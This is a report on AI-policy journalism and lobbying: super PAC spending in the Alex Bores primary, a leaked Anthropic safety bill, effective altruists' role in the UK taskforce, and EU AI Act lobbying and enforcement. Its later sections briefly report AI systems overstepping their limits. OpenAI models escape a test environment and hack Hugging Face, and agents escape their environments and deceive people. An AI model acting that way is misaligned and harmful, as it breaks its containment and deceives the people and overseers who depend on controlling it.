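Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier AI models, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026. POLITICO reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict AI rules, had spent $8 million against him. The group's backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Super PACs may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates.

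Rival super PACs spent more than $18 million supporting Bores, about $12 million of which came from Public First Action, a group backed by Anthropic. Both Anthropic and the rest of the industry therefore brought company money into the race, and Amodei has since written that Anthropic funded efforts to counter Leading the Future.

This story is POLITICO's clearest answer to the charge of one-sidedness because it listed both sides' spending totals together. The evidence is also firmer than in the fellowship stories because super PACs must report what they spend for or against a candidate, so nobody has to infer the payments from a staff member's background.

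The effect of the spending is harder to judge. Leading the Future can point out that a politician closely identified with AI safety law lost, which may make other legislators hesitate to sponsor such laws. Supporters of Bores can answer that voters choose candidates for many reasons and that one primary is not a referendum on AI. The side with less than half the money won, which does not fit the idea that the biggest spender decides an election. But no one knows how Bores would have done without the $8 million spent against him, or without the $18 million spent for him.

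### The leaked Anthropic bill

On 16 October 2026, POLITICO's Owen Dahlkamp reported on a confidential AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. POLITICO also published the draft, so readers could check its wording. This matters because POLITICO's owner has a licensing deal with OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic.

According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the draft set a high bar for blocking a model. The government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal court to issue an order.

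Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would check the companies' models. A company could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. Evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The bill would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

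Anthropic initially defended the bill's text. A spokesperson said it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026), which credited POLITICO with the story, reported that the company also said the bill represented the proposals in its published Advanced AI Framework.

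AI safety writers were much less pleased. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced in July. Obernolte had been one of Bordelon's main examples of a sceptical lawmaker in 2024, but two years later safety advocates preferred his bill to Anthropic's. In the meantime, there had been a summer of incidents involving rogue AI agents, and POLITICO's September poll had found broad public concern about extinction.

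The FRONTIER Act would set standards and licensing requirements for evaluators, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete for business by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The rule against paying for a particular result would not prevent this, because a company could choose an evaluator known for lenient audits.

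The blocking procedure drew more anger. A judge would decide every question without deferring to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noted that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving a dangerous model available. He also thought the draft would probably make it harder to block a model than it is under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Bores was also among the critics, four months after an Anthropic-backed group had spent millions supporting him.

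Hashim found some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better provisions on company security and on AI systems that automate AI research. But the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so any stronger rule would need another act of Congress. That is a serious weakness in a law that would also override many state rules on a fast-moving technology.

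Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, responded within days, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said a small number of congressional offices had received the text after lawmakers asked what the framework would look like as a bill. He promised to revise the wording on preemption so that states would keep an important role, for example in setting standards for evaluators. He also said the damage thresholds came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

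Cimino wanted courts to be able to block a model quickly in an emergency, as they can act on urgent workplace dangers, but also to guard against abuse of that power. Mowshowitz replied that even under workplace safety law, a judge can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He argued that mistakes with frontier AI might be irreversible, so the government should be able to halt a model first and defend the decision afterwards. He acknowledged that officials could abuse this power, and thought they already had, informally, with Anthropic's Fable 5 model. He saw this as a reason to give them a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge.

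In his December post, Amodei defended the courts on different grounds. He argued, without giving an example, that an agency with unlimited discretion over model releases may become lax because nobody forces it to follow a rigorous process, while one that must justify itself to a judge tends to be stricter. Even if he is right about the quality of decisions, his argument does not address Mowshowitz's point about timing. A law could allow a short emergency halt and then require the government to prove its case in court.

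Amodei accepted responsibility for two mistakes. He wrote that Anthropic should not have made the text look like a complete bill and that the preemption language was too broad. He had not read the draft, because the company did not regard it as a major attempt to pass a law. He also insisted that Anthropic had always advocated in private what it proposed in public. The draft is at least a partial exception, since Cimino had said its preemption wording needed to better match the company's framework.

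Safety advocates owed their influence in this episode largely to POLITICO. *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes Anthropic as "long seen as the safety-promoting frontier lab", and the advocates used POLITICO's document against the company much as critics of effective altruism had used the Horizon story. The effect is easier to trace than in the earlier stories because Cimino wrote explicitly in response to criticism of the leaked text. It is less clear what Congress will receive instead. Cimino had promised updated language in October, but by December Amodei was unsure whether Anthropic would draft any more legislation and thought an informal framework might serve lawmakers better.

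## What did Politico Europe report about AI lobbying in Brussels and London?

POLITICO's European newsroom questioned the influence of effective altruists before its Washington newsroom did. On 14 September 2023, a month before the Horizon investigation, it published Laurie Clarke's "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". In Brussels, the main fight that year was over whether the EU's AI Act should bind the companies that build general-purpose AI models or only those that deploy them.

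### Effective altruists and the UK taskforce

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced in June 2023 that Britain would host the first international AI Safety Summit that November. His government also refocused its AI Foundation Model Taskforce on safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025). It later renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft set up a Frontier Model Forum in 2023, so the government and the largest developers were both using the term "frontier".

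Clarke attributed Sunak's change of direction to people who feared an AI catastrophe, and linked them to effective altruism. She raised concerns about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that the government had chosen as a technical partner for the summit. The Citizens, a British journalism nonprofit, investigated the same circle six weeks later and referred readers to her story. Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) sets out what it found:

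- Paul Christiano, who ran ARC and belonged to the taskforce, had worked at OpenAI until 2021. At the time of Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to OpenAI, he was advising the grantmaker and sharing a home with Holden Karnofsky, who later advised ARC.
- David Krueger, one of two "expert researchers" on the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from organisations connected with effective altruism.
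- Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, had co-founded an investment company, Entrepreneur First. Its backers included two founders of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

The government department responsible did not answer when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI. The Citizens also cited Clarke in a campaign report, *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023).

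The taskforce members have ties to different interests. Yoshua Bengio, the best-known scientist on the taskforce, founded a research centre that had taken $10 million from Google and $2.4 million from Open Philanthropy. A reader could cite those grants to call him a friend of either big technology companies or effective altruists, which is a weakness of judging people by their funders.

Hogarth is a better case for the claim of influence, because he ran the taskforce. He had called in the Financial Times for governments to slow the race to "God-like AI", and he had invested in AI safety himself, as The Record reported. A Lords committee questioned him about possible financial conflicts on 12 September, two days before Clarke's story (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Large language models*, transcript, 2023). But Hogarth had published his opinions before Sunak appointed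 him, so Sunak may have chosen him because they already agreed.

In a progress report published a week before Clarke's article, the taskforce argued that a neutral third party had to test the most capable models, since AI companies would otherwise be "marking their own homework" (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Government testing is hard to see as a favour to the companies, but given the taskforce's emphasis on neutrality, it is fair to ask how neutral a partner with ARC's ties to OpenAI could be.

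### How effective altruists took the story

Effective altruists who criticized Clarke objected most to her statement that the movement broadly believes "super-intelligent AI should be pursued at all costs". Several called it plainly false, and it is hard to reconcile with a headline about "doomers". One suggested surveying the movement to settle the matter, but another doubted that a survey would convince outsiders who could see how many effective altruists worked in AI.

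Another argument was about tactics. One organiser thought that the movement had invited stories about a covert group by working quietly with officials, and that steering society without wider public participation might be wrong in any case. Others replied that success brings hostile coverage, and that a British government alert to existential risk was worth a few bad articles. Someone else warned that many EU decision-makers read POLITICO, so the coverage might also harm the movement's standing in the EU.

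When the Horizon story came out in October, a commenter in the forum discussion *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA* linked to this argument as proof that POLITICO had a history of "bad-faith" coverage. One inaccurate sentence is weak evidence of bad faith, but it does justify checking the article's other generalisations about what effective altruists want.

The summit complicates Clarke's headline. Kamala Harris, then US vice president, gave a speech in London that week, and POLITICO covered it under the headline "'Existential to who?' US VP Kamala Harris urges focus on near-term AI risks", according to Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023). A commentator in GZERO Media's *UK AI Safety Summit brings government leaders and AI experts together* recalled fears that the British had leaned too far towards the existential-risk camp, but found that the programme left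 a lot of room for discussion. The people Clarke wrote about probably helped put frontier AI on the agenda, but they could not keep other governments from raising different risks. Their most lasting gain was the taskforce, which the government turned into a permanent AI Safety Institute.

### The fight over general-purpose models in the AI Act

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly by how people would use it. ChatGPT made that difficult, because one model can serve thousands of purposes, both harmless and dangerous. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) uses lobbying registers and documents obtained under freedom of information laws to reconstruct what followed. The group campaigns against corporate lobbying, so its language is partisan, but readers can check its counts and documents.

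In March 2023 Parliament's two lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, objected that this would cover many activities "that are not risky at all". Members registered 67 meetings with lobbyists about AI that month, the most of any month in the period Corporate Europe Observatory studied. By June, Parliament had settled on narrower rules that would require developers of foundation models to show that they had dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to disclose that content was machine-generated and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

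American companies then lobbied the national governments. Google wanted the law to cover only the most capable models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts and to exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent a 134-page table that copied the format of the negotiators' working document, with a column for "Meta's suggestion" where the agreed text would go.

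POLITICO reported that the US government sent European policymakers an informal paper in August 2023 with "suggested edits" to the EU's AI Act. One edit would have required the experts checking foundation models to be only "sufficiently" independent. Corporate Europe Observatory cited the story alongside the company papers. The edit closely resembles Microsoft's request, but this does not prove that Microsoft wrote the American edits, since US officials had their own reasons to protect a leading industry.

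The negotiations broke down on 10 November, when Parliament's representatives walked out after France, Germany and Italy rejected binding rules for foundation models and proposed that developers regulate themselves. Under their proposal, Fortune (2023) explained, the Act would have covered ChatGPT in a high-risk use but not GPT-4, the model underneath it. Kai Zenner, Voss's digital policy adviser, said he had given the law a 0% or 10% chance that day, according to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*.

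The French and German governments had companies of their own to protect. According to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*, the French start-up Mistral had opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer under Cédric O, a former digital minister close to President Emmanuel Macron. Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, had money from the industrial companies SAP and Bosch. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later concluded that these two start-ups had "tipped the scales" after the American companies' much larger effort. Mistral was meanwhile negotiating a partnership with Microsoft, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*. Those talks undercut the argument that lighter rules would help Europe compete with American companies, although a small company may need a large partner whatever the law requires.

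### What the lobbying changed

Companies had better access to senior Commission officials than anyone else. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory counted 97 meetings about AI that these officials had held that year. Of those, 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society and one with academics. It later put the corporate share for the year at 78%.

The Act's final text is a better test of influence, and the result is mixed. Every developer of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training material. Developers must also keep technical documentation, except for free, open-source models that pose no "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than a certain amount of computation. Developers of those models must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious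 incidents, so the three governments did not get pure self-regulation. The Act also kept the copyright disclosure, which Google, Microsoft and Meta had all opposed.

Other provisions are closer to what the companies wanted. The Act lets developers carry out their own evaluations without outside experts. The documentation must cover energy consumption but not the wider environmental impact. In November 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory judged that big technology companies had "largely succeeded" in preventing the rules it thought necessary. But the final deal, which negotiators agreed in December, was stricter than the November deadlock had suggested.

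### Safety groups and other campaigners in Brussels

Campaigners in Brussels were less sharply divided over existential risk than Bordelon's sources in Washington. Corporate Europe Observatory, which focuses mostly on corporate power and present-day harms, quoted a report by the AI governance nonprofit The Future Society on the "corporate irresponsibility" of companies that warn of great dangers while racing to build more capable models. European Digital Rights, a civil liberties network, complained that Parliament's rules for foundation models were too weak. All three groups wanted to impose duties on developers, though for different reasons.

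Campaigners' funding deserves the same questions in Europe as in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, whose huge cryptocurrency donation Bordelon had reported, publishes a newsletter on the AI Act that summarises coverage by POLITICO and other outlets. Readers who follow the law through the newsletter should know that the institute is an interested party. Clarke's article applied this kind of scrutiny in Britain. Two POLITICO stories on AI rules that the newsletter summarised in October 2026 were about European politicians and didn't deal with campaigners' money, but two stories are too few to infer a policy of leniency. Civil society groups also had much less access to lawmakers, with only about one in ten of the meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered in 2023.

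### The Code of Practice and calls for delay

The Act left much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which describes how developers of general-purpose models can meet their obligations (Marcelin and Apraxine, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, 2025). Independent experts began drafting it in September 2024, with comments from nearly 1,000 participants. Tech Policy Press' *How US firms are weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* alleged that the Commission also gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants* reported a similar complaint from Corporate Europe Observatory and its German partner LobbyControl, which said large technology companies had "structural advantages" from early in the process.

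Benifei, who had negotiated the Act, was less gloomy about the result. In July 2025 he and Michael McNamara, who together led Parliament's monitoring of the law, called the final Code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). Their approval is useful evidence because they had wanted strict rules and acknowledged the intense lobbying.

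More than 45 business leaders, joined by Mistral, also called for a two-year pause, or "clock stop", on the Act, according to Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025). The Commission refused. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement starting a year later for new models and two years later for existing ones, according to the law firm King & Spalding.

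The request was more successful in another part of the law. In June 2026, EU governments gave final approval to a package of changes that EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes as streamlining. Important rules for high-risk uses of AI now start later than planned, which gives companies that use AI in sensitive areas more time. The rules for AI models became enforceable on schedule, on 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported, so developers of new models gained no extra time.

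### Enforcement in 2026

The law's first difficult case came from an incident before that date, in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, summarises a New York Times report that it was unclear how the Act applied to the breach, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Microsoft had asked in 2023 for models not on the market to be exempt. Its lobbying may not explain the gap, since product laws commonly start at the point of sale, but the incident shows that such an exemption can leave out breaches that happen during testing.

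POLITICO's Pieter Haeck and Anne McElvoy reported that Voss had attacked the Commission's response to the summer's hacking incidents, telling a POLITICO podcast that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. Voss belongs to the same party as Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and had resisted a broad high-risk label for ChatGPT three years earlier, so his complaint carries more weight than one from a habitual critic of industry. The safety unit in the Commission's AI Office had only about 40 people.

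At about the same time, Haeck and Mathieu Pollet reported that the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, would keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. She cited AI agents that had escaped their environments and deceived people. Her argument rested on events that anyone could examine, whereas the people Clarke covered in 2023 had been asking Sunak to act largely on forecasts.

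By mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had described the incidents as the first test of the new powers. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that The Future Society and two other groups wrote to EU leaders in November to demand full enforcement, including fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to check what developers report, because the most demanding duties still rely on the companies' own declarations.
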